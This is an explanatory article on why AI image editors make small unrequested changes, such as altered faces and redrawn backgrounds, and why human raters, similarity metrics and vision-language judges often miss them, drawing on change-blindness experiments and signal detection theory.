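# Human and model blindness to small unrequested changes in edited images

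## What counts as an unrequested change, and who checks for it

An instruction-based image editor is an AI model that takes a picture and a written request, such as "add a hat", and returns a new version of the picture. OpenAI, Google and Black Forest Labs make them. These editors now carry out most simple requests, but they also tend to alter things nobody asked them to change, such as a face, the grain of a wall or a cup at the back of the room. Many of these changes are small, and people often miss them, as do the automatic checks developers use to compare and train editors.

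In July 2026 the journalist Mischa Anouk Smith described one such edit in Marie Claire UK's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking. At First I Laughed It Off*. Her boyfriend was photographing her in a spotted outfit when a woman walked past with a dalmatian. He told Smith to hold out an arm as if holding a leash, then uploaded the photo to an AI platform and asked for a dog. The platform added the dog but also changed Smith's face, giving her a beaming smile with straight white teeth, higher cheekbones, smoother skin and tidier eyebrows. Smith noticed the changes to her face before she saw the dog, but her boyfriend had not noticed them.

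A viewer who raises no objection to a picture like that may not have seen the change, may have seen it and not minded, or may have liked the new face better. Smith says her boyfriend didn't see it, but another viewer might well have preferred the whiter teeth. An approving score looks the same in all three cases, and much of the evidence about edited images consists of approving scores.

### Requested, entailed and unrequested changes

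The differences between the source image (before the edit) and the edited image (what the editor returns) fall into three kinds. A *requested change* is one the instruction asks for. An *entailed change* is one the instruction does not name but that follows physically from a requested change, such as the shadow of an added dog. Any other difference is an *unrequested change*.

*GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a test set of 1,200 editing tasks based on requests that people had posted online, gives the example of replacing a person's cotton shirt with a silk one. The new texture and sheen are requested. Because silk hangs differently from cotton, the edit also entails new folds and sharper highlights on the shirt. A slightly different face, dimmer light in the background or a wall that has moved would be unrequested, and Jiang and colleagues say a good editor must keep these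 things as they were. They use the term "visual consistency" for how well an edited image keeps what should have stayed the same, which other papers call "preservation".

Most of the trouble with this definition comes from changes that the requested edit entails. Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) collected 900 edits in *PICABench* to test whether editors get the physics right. Removing an object should also remove its shadow, its reflections and its effects on whatever it was touching. Their list of effects also includes refraction, light sources, materials that bend, and changes of state such as melting or a new season. An editor that deletes a lamp but leaves its shadow on the table has changed too little, and a checker that only counts differences would reward it for leaving the shadow.

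Whether a change counts as unrequested also depends on the scene. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives, as one example of unintended change, an editor that is told to remove a sign and also shifts the lighting of the whole scene. That is clearly a fault if the sign was painted, but removing a neon sign from a photo taken at night should darken the street. One step of the paper's method discards any difference that the instruction requests or directly implies. However, a text-only language model performs this step using only the instruction and a list of differences, without seeing either picture, so it can't distinguish the two cases unless the list mentions neon.

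Some developers set a stricter rule. Alekseenko, Gordeev and colleagues (2026), who built the compact open-source editor *VIBE*, treat any change that the instruction does not explicitly request as an issue. They don't seem to want to forbid the dalmatian's shadow, as a literal reading would, since they paid people to photograph real scenes before and after a change, with the camera locked in place, partly so that the editor would learn correct shadows and reflections.

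An unexpected result may be an unrequested change or a requested change done badly. In *EditInspector* (Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers checked 783 edits, and their majority verdict on 77% of them was "Accurate, But Unexpected". In one of these, the instruction was to turn a teardrop-shaped cutout in a door into a star. The editor made a star, but it was tilted, which is a flaw in the requested change. A grey line also appeared beneath the star and the wall looked different, and neither change was requested. The label covers both kinds of problem, so the 77% can't serve as a rate of unrequested change.

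### The main kinds

Smith's photo shows changes to identity and skin. Chen and colleagues report a milder version, in which an instruction to add glasses also alters the person's hair and skin. Texture changes, such as brick getting smoother or fabric losing its weave, are harder to pinpoint. *SR-Edit* (2026), which proposes a way to protect the parts of a picture outside the edit, notes that texture inconsistencies, loss of identity and subtle background changes can all occur even when the edit itself succeeds.

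Unrequested changes include a colour cast, which is a faint tint over the whole frame, and a sideways shift of the whole picture by a pixel or two. *ConserveEdit* (2026), a paper on limiting drift over a long series of edits, simulates an editor that adds a colour cast with probability 0.30, shifts the picture by one or two pixels with probability 0.20, and changes the colour of the face with probability 0.15. These are simulation settings, not measurements of a real editor, but they give an idea of the size of the changes at issue. Hardly anyone would see a one-pixel shift, though it alters pixel values along every edge in the picture. Larger changes of layout include a new camera angle or a different crop.

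Editing models can add or remove small objects without being asked. Chen and colleagues show an example from their own editor, which they had trained specifically to leave the rest of an image alone. When told to include a delicious cake, it added the cake but also replaced the dish that was already there. The remaining kind of unrequested change is to text. The wording on product labels can change, and stray lettering can appear. In its *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, OpenAI tells users to list what an edit must preserve, naming identity, geometry, layout, lighting and labels, and to rule out unwanted text, logos and watermarks.

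These kinds of changes rarely occur alone. Crowdworkers in the study by Yosef and colleagues found an average of six differences per edit, including the requested one.

### Why editors redraw the whole picture

A person retouching a photo by hand paints over part of it and leaves the other pixels where they were. Most current editors do something else:

1. An encoder compresses the source image into a latent, a much smaller grid of numbers that a matching decoder can turn back into a picture.
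2. The editor fills a second grid of the same kind with random noise.
3. A large network takes in the noise, the source latent and the instruction, and removes a little of the noise everywhere in the grid. It repeats this, often for dozens of steps.
4. The decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

This process keeps none of the original pixels. It regenerates even the background, which matches the old one only as closely as the network can reproduce it. *SpotEdit* (Qin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) names FLUX.1 Kontext from Black Forest Labs and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit as editors that regenerate the whole image this way, including regions that need no edit.

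The network usually does this part well. Qin and colleagues found that regions outside the edit settle early in the process and end up close to the source. But editors still change an image when told to leave it alone. In *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave four editors that instruction and fed each result back in for ten rounds. They compared the last picture with the original using LPIPS, a learned distance score on which 0 means no difference. For photographs of living creatures, the distances were 0.36 for FLUX.2, 0.66 for Seedream 4.0, 0.82 for Qwen Image 2.0 and 0.87 for an editor based on Stable Diffusion 3. Ten rounds exaggerate what happens in a single edit, but none of the change was requested. In the two editors whose internals they could examine, Wang and colleagues traced most of the drift in tone and overall structure to the network in step 3,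 while the compression adds a steadier error.

Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026), in *Déjà-VAE*, describe how the intended edit is typically strong and sits in one place, while the unrequested drift is weak and spread over the whole picture. This makes the result harder to check, because attention goes to the edit.

In mask-based inpainting, the user marks the region to change and the software keeps the original pixels everywhere else. Qin and colleagues object that this limits flexibility. Newer editors appeal to users partly because they don't require a mask. OpenAI explains in its *image generation* guide that its GPT Image models treat a mask as guidance and may not follow its exact shape. In its *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide*, it warns that repeated edits can still change details the user meant to preserve. If every pixel in a region must stay the same, OpenAI advises pasting the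 approved edit back into the original image.

Pasting works, but it also keeps entailed changes out of the frozen region. If the dalmatian's shadow falls outside the pasted area, the shadow is lost.

Regeneration explains how Smith's teeth could change, but not why they came out whiter. Clare McGlynn, a law professor whom Smith interviewed, sees traditional views of women and beauty in the result, which is plausible given the training data. Alekseenko and colleagues, for instance, added 48 million images chosen for their visual appeal to their editor's training data so that it would produce appealing pictures. An editor trained mostly on attractive photographs could easily make a face more attractive when redrawing it from scratch. Nobody has tested this on Smith's photo, and the article does not name the platform.

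### The checkers

Three kinds of checker look for unrequested changes, and each has blind spots. *Human raters*, usually paid crowdworkers or trained annotators, compare the original and edited images by eye. *Similarity metrics*, such as LPIPS, are formulas or small networks that score how alike two images are. *Vision-language judges* are models that take images and text as input and answer in text. Developers prompt them to score an edit or choose the better of two.

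Developers compare image editors on standard tests called benchmarks. According to Jiang and colleagues, early ones such as KontextBench relied mainly on human raters, which is expensive and hard to scale up. AnyEdit-Bench and ICE-Bench turned to similarity metrics, with a different one for each aspect of an edit, but the scores were hard to combine into an overall judgment. ImgEdit-Bench, GEdit-Bench and UnicBench then used large vision-language models such as GPT-4o for the whole evaluation.

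The same checkers also filter the data used to train editors. Each training example is a triplet of source image, instruction and edited image, and the data need filtering because other models produce many of the edited images. Alekseenko and colleagues trained on about 15 million triplets. Their main filter was a vision-language model that they had tuned on 12,335 examples to rate edits, and they also checked whether the face still belonged to the same person. For one batch of portraits, they estimated each person's age before and after the edit as well. If the edit had nothing to do with age, the filter allowed an apparent change of up to three years. Some tolerance is unavoidable because age estimates are noisy, but a face that looks three years younger is close to what Smith was complaining about. Any faulty edit that passes the filter becomes an example of correct editing, and Alekseenko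 and colleagues found that later training on clean data did not fully remove the faults that noisy early data had introduced.

Jiang and colleagues trained a vision-language model to judge consistency, using many pairs of edits labeled by which one had preserved more. For edits to a single object or person, they used an ensemble of similarity metrics to choose the label, so those labels don't reflect changes that the metrics cannot detect.

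The checker's last use is as a reward, which gives it the most direct influence on the editor. A *reward model* is a model whose score serves as the training signal for another model. It is used in reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score attempts but no correct answer to copy. In Chen and colleagues' version, the editor receives a source image and an instruction and produces a group of candidate edits, and the reward model scores each one. The training algorithm compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the editor's parameters so that edits like the better candidates become more likely and edits like the worse ones less likely. This process repeats over many images. Chen and colleagues take their reward from a vision-language judge that lists faults in each candidate, and they use a pixel comparison and human raters only to test the finished editor. During training,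 the editor's only information about what makes a good edit comes from the reward. Training therefore does nothing to remove an unrequested change that the reward model misses, and it will teach the editor to smooth skin if the reward model happens to score smooth skin a little higher.

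## Why people miss changes between two pictures

*Change blindness* is people's failure to notice a change between two views of a scene. Simons and Ambinder (2005), in *Change Blindness*, trace experiments on it back to the 1950s, when the displays were mostly simple arrays of dots or letters. Interest grew in the 1990s, once researchers tried photographs and real encounters. Grimes (1996) swapped the heads of two people in a photograph while the observer's eyes were moving, and half of the observers missed it. Simons and Levin (1998) had an experimenter start a conversation with each participant. Two people carrying a door then passed between them, and a second experimenter took the first one's place. About half of the participants kept talking without noticing the switch.

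In these experiments, researchers asked people whether they had noticed a change, or told them to find one. The results therefore reflect whether people missed the change and have little to do with whether they tolerated or preferred it.

### The flicker experiment

The best-known test comes from Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*. An observer watches a screen on which two versions of a photograph alternate:

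1. The original appears for 240 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen for 80 milliseconds.
2. The original appears again for 240 milliseconds, followed by another blank.
3. The altered version appears twice in the same way.
4. The cycle repeats until the observer presses a key or 60 seconds have passed.

Each version therefore lasts 640 milliseconds before the other replaces it, which Rensink and colleagues count as one alternation. After pressing the key, the observer must say what changed and where, which makes lucky guesses unlikely.

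Each of the 48 colour photographs showed a real scene in which one object changed colour, moved, or appeared and disappeared. The changes were large. In one picture, a railing behind some people shifted by 3 degrees of visual angle, about a ninth of the picture's width. Observers knew what kinds of change to expect and had six practice trials.

Rensink and colleagues also sorted the changes by how interesting the changed object was. An object was of *central interest* if at least three of five other people mentioned it when briefly describing the scene, and of *marginal interest* if none did. The marginal changes were on average about 20% larger in area, so size alone would have made them easier to find.

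Observers needed an average of 7.3 alternations (4.7 seconds) to find a central change and 17.1 alternations (10.9 seconds) to find a marginal one. They needed 16.2 alternations to notice that the railing had moved, but only 4.0 for a helicopter that moved about as far. For some pictures they needed more than 80 alternations, or about 50 seconds, to find a change that was obvious once they had seen it.

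The team then removed the blanks. People now found the same changes in 1.4 alternations on average, less than a second, and it no longer mattered whether the object was of central or marginal interest. Only ten people took part in each version, but a twelvefold difference in search time for marginal changes is large enough to detect with a small sample.

Two further versions of the experiment ruled out simpler explanations. One explanation was that observers saw each picture too briefly to memorize it, since each appeared for 240 milliseconds and memorizing a picture takes roughly 400. Rensink and colleagues filled the blank between the two identical pictures, so that each version stayed on screen for an unbroken 560 milliseconds, but search times barely improved. The other explanation was that flickering makes objects hard to see. Before each trial, the team showed a word or two naming a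 part of the scene. Observers found the change much faster when the cue named the part that changed, so they could evidently see objects through the flicker when they knew what to look for. When the cue was always correct, the gap between central and marginal objects shrank and was no longer significant.

### The missing motion signal

A change in full view produces a brief motion signal at that spot, which vision researchers call a transient. The transient draws attention to the spot, and the observer sees the change. When a blank screen separates the two pictures, the whole picture vanishes and returns, which produces transients everywhere and masks the one from the change. The observer then has to search the picture item by item, starting with whatever seems most interesting. This explains both the long search times and the advantage of central objects.

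An eye movement has much the same effect as a blank screen. The eyes move in rapid jumps called saccades, and during each jump the image smears across the retina. Researchers had thought that people miss changes made during saccades because of something special about eye movements. Rensink and colleagues argued that the smear explains much, and perhaps all, of this blindness, because a blank screen produced the same effect without any particular eye movement.

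A blank hides the transient, but it also briefly removes the picture, and either could cause people to miss the change. To separate the two, O'Regan, Rensink and Clark (1999) left the photograph on the screen and flashed a few "mudsplashes" over it at the moment of the change, like mud hitting a windscreen. These shapes did not cover the change, so anyone who knew where to look could see it happen. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, report that people in these experiments still showed substantial change blindness, although they needed fewer alternations than with a blank. Drawing attention elsewhere is therefore enough to make people miss a visible change.

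Simons and colleagues later showed that people miss changes even when nothing distracts them. They dissolved one version of a photograph into the other over 12 seconds, so smoothly that no strong transient occurred. A comparison group saw the original for 11.25 seconds, a grey blank for a quarter of a second and then the altered version. Both groups knew that something would change and had to click on it. Another nine people saw the two versions swap instantly, with no blank. In one set of pictures an object appeared or vanished, and in the other an object or region changed colour.

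| How the change happened | Object added or removed | Colour changed |
|---|---|---|
| Instant swap in place | 97% found | 92% found |
| Swap across a blank screen | 57% found | 41% found |
| Dissolve over 12 seconds | 64% found | 31% found |
| Guess from a single picture | 16% correct | 20% correct |

For the last row, people saw only one picture of each pair and clicked on whatever they thought the experimenters might change. They were sometimes right, so some of the "found" changes were lucky clicks. If everyone who missed a change guessed as well as this group, the true detection rate for gradual colour changes would be about 14% rather than 31%.

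People noticed slightly more object changes with the dissolve than with the blank, though the difference could be chance. They noticed fewer colour changes with the dissolve, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Simons and colleagues suggest two reasons for the reversal. A half-faded chimney looks odd, which reveals the change, but every shade between red and blue is a plausible colour. People may also search differently, memorising the picture when they expect a blank but wrongly trusting the change to catch their eye when they watch a dissolve. One person in a pilot study realised this and began shutting their eyes until the end of each dissolve, deliberately restoring the interruption that the experimenters had removed.

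### Forgotten, or never compared?

Without a transient, the brief visual signal that a sudden change normally produces, a viewer must retain the first picture and compare it with the second to notice a change. Researchers have disagreed about which of these steps fails.

Rensink and colleagues thought people miss changes because the second picture overwrites their memory of the first, except for the few items they are attending to at that moment. Part of their evidence was timing. Iconic memory, a detailed trace of what the eyes have just seen, lasts about 300 milliseconds, and the blank between their pictures lasted only 80. If the trace had survived the blank, an object that moved would have appeared in two places at once, and observers could have looked for doubles. They also found that cues naming the wrong part of the scene didn't help, and concluded that having attended to an object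 earlier is no use once attention has moved on.

O'Regan and Noë (2001) went further and argued that people keep no internal picture of a scene. On this kind of view, people don't need to store the details of a room because they can look again. Simons and Ambinder reject the strongest version because people detect some changes, which would be impossible without a record of what came before.

Two later experiments described by Simons and Ambinder suggest that people often keep the record but never use it. Hollingworth and Henderson (2002) found that people who had missed a change to an object they had looked at could still recognise the object on a memory test. Mitroff, Simons and Levin (2004) found that people who had missed a change recognised each version of the changed object more often than chance would predict. The door experiment also shows that attention to an object isn't sufficient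 for noticing that it has changed, though it may be necessary. People presumably attend to the person they are talking to, and half of them still missed the switch.

Rensink came to accept that change blindness can't settle whether people keep a detailed record of what they saw. *Change blindness*, a separate 2005 article by Simons and Rensink, gives four ways someone could have a detailed record of the first picture and still miss the change. The record might fade, or the second picture might replace it, before any comparison takes place. It might be in a part of the visual system that conscious comparison can't reach, such as the pathways that guide movement. It might be in a format that doesn't allow comparison. Or the record might be usable, but the person might never make the comparison because time ran out or the task didn't call for it. No experiment had excluded all four, so a missed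 change is weak evidence of how much of either picture a person took in.

Simons and Rensink also distinguish perceiving a change from inferring one. Many people fail to notice a building in a photograph fade away over 12 seconds. When they see the first frame again, they infer that the building has gone by comparing the frame with their longer-term memory of the later scene. Someone who glances back at a source image after studying the edit may infer changes in the same way.

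Rensink (2004) reported that some observers in the flicker task sense that something is changing before they can find it, which he called "mindsight". Simons and Ambinder are sceptical, and point out that people might half see a change and wait to confirm it before they report it. This matters for ratings because someone who vaguely feels that an edited portrait is "off" may mark it down without being able to name the fault.

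### Which changes people notice

Among the object changes that Simons and colleagues tested, the changed area ranged from 0.4% to 9.5% of the picture, but its size did not predict whether people found the change. The amount by which the colour changed did not predict this either. In the second experiment, with a blank between the pictures, people were a little better at finding changes with less contrast, a result the experimenters found difficult to interpret. The same pictures tended to be hard in both the blank and the dissolve conditions, so some changes are harder to find than others, but none of these physical measures predicted which ones. Most of the changes were easy to spot when the pictures were swapped instantly, so the finding can't be extended to a one-pixel shift or a faint tint, which a person might miss with any display.

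Researchers have argued at more length about *salience*, the degree to which part of a picture stands out from the rest. Simons and Ambinder say that people more readily detect changes to objects that are visually distinctive or central to the meaning of the scene. The effect of distinctiveness makes sense if distinctive objects attract attention and people notice changes by paying attention to them.

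In *Saliency predicts change detection in pictures of natural scenes*, Wright (2005) found that salience, as rated by human viewers, predicted change detection. Wright also measured the change in each pair of pictures with nine visual filters, covering brightness, colour, orientation, density of edges and fineness of detail, but none was significantly related to either detection or the salience ratings. The kind of thing that changed did matter, as objects were rated more salient than shadows and changes to them were easier to detect. Stirk and Underwood (2007) likewise found that salience computed by an algorithm did not predict how quickly people found a change, but that it mattered whether the changed object suited the theme of the scene.

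The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "salience". Detection correlates with how salient people judge something to be, but mostly not with the salience a formula computes from the pixels. The task may account for some of the remaining disagreement. Underwood and Foulsham, in *Visual saliency and semantic incongruency influence eye movements when inspecting pictures*, recorded where people looked in photographs of rooms. Highly salient objects drew the eyes early, but only when people were trying to take in the picture as a whole. People searching for a particular object look where it is likely to be.

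In the original flicker experiment, the advantage of central objects all but disappeared when observers had a reliable cue. This suggests that the advantage came from interest in the objects, because vivid colours or sharp edges should have preserved some of it. *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that pixel differences are also a poor guide to which changes vision-language models spot, and that even the best of 13 models spotted only 40.7% of the changes to web pages.

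Interest also varies from person to person. Simons and Ambinder cite an experiment by Werner and Thies (2000) in which experts in American football were better than novices at spotting meaningful changes to football scenes. In another study, mentioned by Simons and Rensink, social drug users were more likely than non-users to notice changes to drug paraphernalia. This difference in interest may be why Mischa Anouk Smith noticed her altered face at once and her boyfriend didn't. Few people know someone's face as well as that person does, and a paid rater has usually never seen the face before.

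Wright's result for shadows implies that raters may miss errors in an edit's physics, because they are less likely to notice a wrong shadow than a wrong object.

### People expect to notice

Most people believe they would notice the changes in these experiments. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) takes its most striking figures from a study by Levin, Momen, Drivdahl and Simons (2000). People who read about earlier experiments predicted 83% success in detecting changes that only 11% of the original viewers had detected. They were just as confident when asked to imagine a gap of more than an hour between the two views.

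In a later study, Levin and colleagues asked people to explain their predictions, and fewer than 15% mentioned memory. Some said that the change would "just pop out". Changes in everyday life often do, because most happen in full view and produce a transient. From that experience, people seem to expect the same even when there is no transient.

Beck and colleagues studied one part of this overconfidence, the belief that people notice changes equally well whether or not they are looking for them. They photographed scenes such as a living room and an office, each containing 4 to 11 objects. A picture appeared for two seconds, and after a blank screen lasting a fifth of a second it returned with one object replaced by another. The experimenters told 23 people to find the change. They told another 102 to search the scene for a pair of eyeglasses, and asked only afterwards whether anything had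 changed. Each person in this second group did a single trial, because hearing the question would lead them to look for changes in any later trial.

The people searching for eyeglasses missed more changes, and the gap was widest in the crowded scenes. Two other groups, who only predicted how well they would do, expected no gap, regardless of the number of objects. Their predictions became less inaccurate when Beck and colleagues explained the difference between the two tasks, but using more sensitive measures in a third experiment did not improve them further.

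The eyeglasses task seems much like checking whether an editor has added a hat. The rater is right to focus on the hat, and any unrequested change is incidental to that check. An overconfident rater who has checked the hat and seen nothing else wrong will take this as good evidence that nothing else is wrong. Beck and colleagues describe the same mistake in a witness who is sure that a purse was never on the chair because they think they would have noticed it disappear.

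*Inattentional blindness* is a related effect in which people absorbed in one thing fail to see something else in front of them. Unlike change blindness, it requires no change and no comparison with an earlier view. According to Rensink and colleagues, people generally see the unexpected object if they suspect that it might appear, because even thinly spread attention is enough to detect its presence. Change blindness occurs even when people expect a change. Observers in the flicker experiment knew that every picture contained a change and still took ten seconds to find the marginal ones.

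### What carries over to judging edits

Placing the source and the edited image side by side removes the transient, because neither picture moves. To compare them, the rater must look back and forth, remembering some detail each time. Simons and Rensink estimate that a person can attend to four or five items at once but can see only one change at a time. The edits that Yosef and colleagues collected contained six differences on average, so checking one thoroughly requires a slow search of the picture for each difference.

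In a side-by-side display, unlike in most of the laboratory tasks, the source image stays visible. Raters can look back at it, so a poor memory does less harm, but they can still fail to compare the two pictures. A rater who never thinks to check the wall behind the subject will miss a change in its texture, however long both pictures stay on the screen. The laboratory detection rates come from pictures shown one after the other, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages for pictures shown side by side.

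If the two pictures instead occupy the same place on the screen and switch instantly, the transient comes back. Under this condition, observers needed 1.4 alternations rather than 17.1 to find a change, and they found more than nine in ten changes. This small alteration to the display helps a great deal, but raters benefit only if the study's designer chooses to show the pictures this way. A blank of 80 milliseconds between the pictures was enough to spoil the benefit, and a slow crossfade would reproduce the dissolve.

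The laboratory pictures were identical outside one region, but most current image editors redraw the whole frame. If the editor has also shifted the picture by a pixel or two, switching between the versions will make every edge jump at once, and those transients could hide a local one much as a blank does. Aligning the pictures first would help with the shift but not with texture that the editor has redrawn everywhere. Viewers may also miss some colour changes even when the switch is instant. All nine observers in the control group of Simons and colleagues missed one colour change that was large in hue but altered the contrast by only 2%. A colour cast that leaves brightness unchanged could be hard to see for the same reason, though this result came from a single picture and the experimenters treated the idea as a possibility to explore.

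The requested edit can itself distract the rater. A rater who knows there should be a new dog looks for it, and when the pictures switch in place, the dog will usually produce the strongest transient on the screen. It could then act like a mudsplash, pulling attention away from a smaller change to the face. None of these experiments tested a large expected change alongside a small unexpected one, so this is an extrapolation, though it follows directly from the mechanism.

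In the cueing results, people found changes much faster when told the right part of the scene, and slightly slower, though not significantly so in statistical terms, when told the wrong part. A rater who answers separate questions about the face, the lettering and the background is therefore likely to catch more changes than one who only says whether the edit looks good, and an irrelevant question will probably slow the rater very little. But the questions have to name the right things, and an editor can alter something nobody thought to ask about.

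Changes are harder to notice when people edit the same picture many times. Each result may differ only slightly from the one before, as in a dissolve, and there is a wait between versions, as with a blank. People who compare each result only with the previous one would miss much of the drift that builds up over ten rounds. Switching between the latest result and the original, in the same position, shows all of that drift in a single step.

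## How well human raters catch unrequested changes in edited images

People who rate edited images must look for unrequested changes, judge whether the edit followed the instruction, and judge whether the result looks good, often for a small fixed payment per item. Developers still usually treat these ratings as the standard that automatic checkers should match.

### The rating task

Yosef and colleagues used an unusually detailed form. For each edit, three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the instruction and the pictures before and after. All of them had passed a qualification test. Each worker then went through these steps:

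1. Rate the edit as "Accurate", "Accurate, But Unexpected", "Inaccurate, Reflects Instruction" or "Inaccurate".
2. Explain anything that clashes with the instruction, the scene or common sense, and comment on technical flaws such as blur.
3. Report any artifacts, meaning unintended distortions or anomalies, and grade them as mild or significant.
4. Check a machine-written description of the main difference between the pictures, correct it if necessary, and add the other differences if there are artifacts.

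Step 3 comes closest to a question about unrequested changes, but a badly drawn requested object also counts as an artifact. By majority vote, 38% of the edits had significant artifacts, 57% had mild ones and 2% had none.

The descriptions from step 4 show what careful raters can find. For the instruction "Let the floor be made of wood", the final list had six changes. The carpet had become wood, as requested. The other five changes were unrequested: a door appeared, the bottom of a fridge grew, a yellow box grew, the text on the box vanished, and some other text turned into an image.

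The order of the steps may still have caused raters to omit differences. The machine-written description pointed them to the main difference, which is normally the requested one, and they added others only if they had already reported artifacts. Someone who overlooked the new door in step 3 had little reason to look for it in step 4. The average of six differences per edit includes only those that raters found, so the true number could well be higher.

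Workers earned $0.70 per edit, or about $18 an hour, so they spent roughly two minutes and twenty seconds on each edit, including writing their explanations.

Other researchers ask raters to compare two edits. Jiang and colleagues' VCReward-Bench contains 3,506 pairs of edits, each pair made from the same source image and instruction. Experts judged separately which edit followed the instruction better, which had better visual quality, which preserved more of the original and which was better overall. For each judgment, they could prefer one edit, call both good or call both bad. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many experts judged each pair or how often they agreed.

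The benchmark includes a pair of edits only if the experts preferred one for consistency and did not rate it worse on any of the other three questions. This excludes every pair in which the experts saw no difference in consistency. It also excludes pairs in which they saw that one edit had preserved more of the original image but liked the other better overall, as would happen if they noticed unrequested whiter teeth and approved of them. The benchmark therefore can't show how often people miss unrequested changes or prefer them. It is also a weak test of automatic judges, because the more consistent edit in each pair is always at least as good overall. A judge that ignored consistency and picked the better edit overall would be wrong only on pairs that the experts had rated equal overall.

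Two earlier collections, both called EditReward-Bench, also contain pairs of edits with human preferences. Jiang and colleagues count about 3,000 pairs in the one by Luo and colleagues (2025) and 1,500 in the one by Wu and colleagues (2025).

### Agreement between raters

Yosef and colleagues report average agreement of 80% to 86% among their raters. Their more detailed figures imply that agreement here means the share of the three raters who gave the most common answer. On a yes-or-no question, that share can't fall below 67%, even if all three guess, because at least two of them must give the same answer.

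*Fleiss' kappa* is a stricter measure because it subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. When asked whether the edited object fit the rest of the scene, all three raters agreed on 57% of the edits. On the other 43%, only one of the three pairs of raters matched, so pairs agreed 0.57 + 0.43/3, or 71%, of the time. But about four in five answers were "no", and two people who said "no" at random that often would match 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time. Kappa is therefore about 0.1, even though the average agreement on this question was 86%.

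The published kappas for this question and the one on technical flaws are between 0.01 and 0.20, which statisticians call "slight" agreement. Agreement about artifacts was "fair" (0.21 to 0.40). Raters reached "moderate" agreement (above 0.41) only on whether the edit was accurate.

Raters may have disagreed about artifacts because they found different ones, which could happen if they searched different parts of the image and stopped when they had seen enough. They may also have seen the same artifacts but disagreed about whether these counted. Kappa would be equally low in both cases, so it can't show which happened. High agreement wouldn't prove accuracy either, since three raters who all miss an added door would still agree perfectly.

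### Judging a picture without the original

Someone who reads a newsletter or scrolls through social media sees only the edited picture. Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, tested how well people do in that position. Nightingale altered photographs by hand in five ways:

- airbrushing, such as whitening teeth or removing wrinkles, spots and sweat
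- adding or removing an object, or part of one
- distorting the geometry, for example by skewing the top of a bridge
- removing a shadow or making it fall the wrong way
- doing all four in the same photo

Each participant looked at ten photos of different scenes, half of them altered, and said whether each had been digitally altered. There was no time limit. In the first experiment, only participants who thought a photo was altered had to pick the grid square they thought contained the alteration. In the second, which used new photos, everyone had to pick a square.

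| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 707 | 659 |
| Altered photos identified as altered | 60% | 65% |
| Untouched photos wrongly called altered | 28% | 42% |
| Alterations located | 45% | 56% |
| Alterations located by chance | 24% | 17% to 23% |

Participants did only slightly better than guessing, although they typically spent 24 to 30 seconds on each photo. In 18% of the altered-photo trials in the second experiment, they correctly said the photo was altered but pointed to the wrong place. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, and in other cases people may have sensed that something was wrong without finding it.

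Airbrushing was especially hard to detect. Participants in the second experiment seldom both recognised that a photo was airbrushed and located the change. Nightingale and colleagues point out that whiter teeth or fewer wrinkles on an unfamiliar face don't contradict anything a viewer knows. The same is true of many changes that image editors make. For example, a viewer who has never seen a room has no reason to suspect that a cup is missing from the back of it.

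In Nightingale's second experiment, the average colour difference per pixel between the original and altered photos had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of people who spotted the alteration. In the change-blindness experiments by Simons and colleagues, the size of the changed area did not predict detection. The results may differ because Simons and colleagues changed one object or region at a time, whereas a fifth of Nightingale's altered photos combined four alterations, which changed more pixels and gave people more chances to find something. The correlation in Nightingale's first experiment was only 0.34 and could have been due to chance. File compression may have lowered it by adding noise to the measurements.

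People seem to accept a shadow as long as it looks roughly right, even when it is physically impossible and should reveal that the picture was altered. *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, 2019) reports seven later experiments in which people caught more of these errors when they were larger, but still did poorly overall.

Raters do better when they have the original, but they can still miss changes. Nightingale and colleagues cite an experiment by Scott-Brown, Baker and Orbach in which change blindness persisted when two pictures were side by side.

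### Measuring a rater

Participants in Nightingale's second experiment caught more of the altered photos than those in the first, but they also raised more false alarms. *Signal detection theory* provides a way to compare them. It separates a person's ability to distinguish changed from unchanged pictures from their willingness to say "changed". A *hit* is a report of a change that is really there, and a false alarm is a report of one that isn't. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two rates:

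d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who says "changed" equally often for changed and unchanged pictures has a d′ of 0. In Nightingale and colleagues' experiments, d′ was 0.80 in the first and 0.56 in the second, so the second group was worse at telling altered photos from unaltered ones, despite catching more alterations. The second experiment used different photos, which may have been harder.

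Suppose that rater A catches 60% of unrequested changes and raises false alarms on 10% of clean edits, while rater B catches 80% and raises false alarms on 30%:

- Rater A: d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53
- Rater B: d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.30) = 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.37 (after rounding)

Rater B catches more changes than rater A but is worse at telling edits with unrequested changes from clean ones. B's hit rate is higher because B reports changes more readily. If A reported changes readily enough to raise false alarms on 30% of clean edits, A would catch about 84% of the changes, assuming A's sensitivity stayed the same.

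A developer might still be right to hire B. If 95 out of 100 edits contain an unrequested change, which is close to the share of edits with artifacts in Yosef and colleagues' study, A will catch 57 of them and B will catch 76. Neither is likely to raise more than one or two false alarms, because only five edits are clean. If only five of the 100 edits contain a change, A will catch three and raise about 10 false alarms, while B will catch four and raise about 29.

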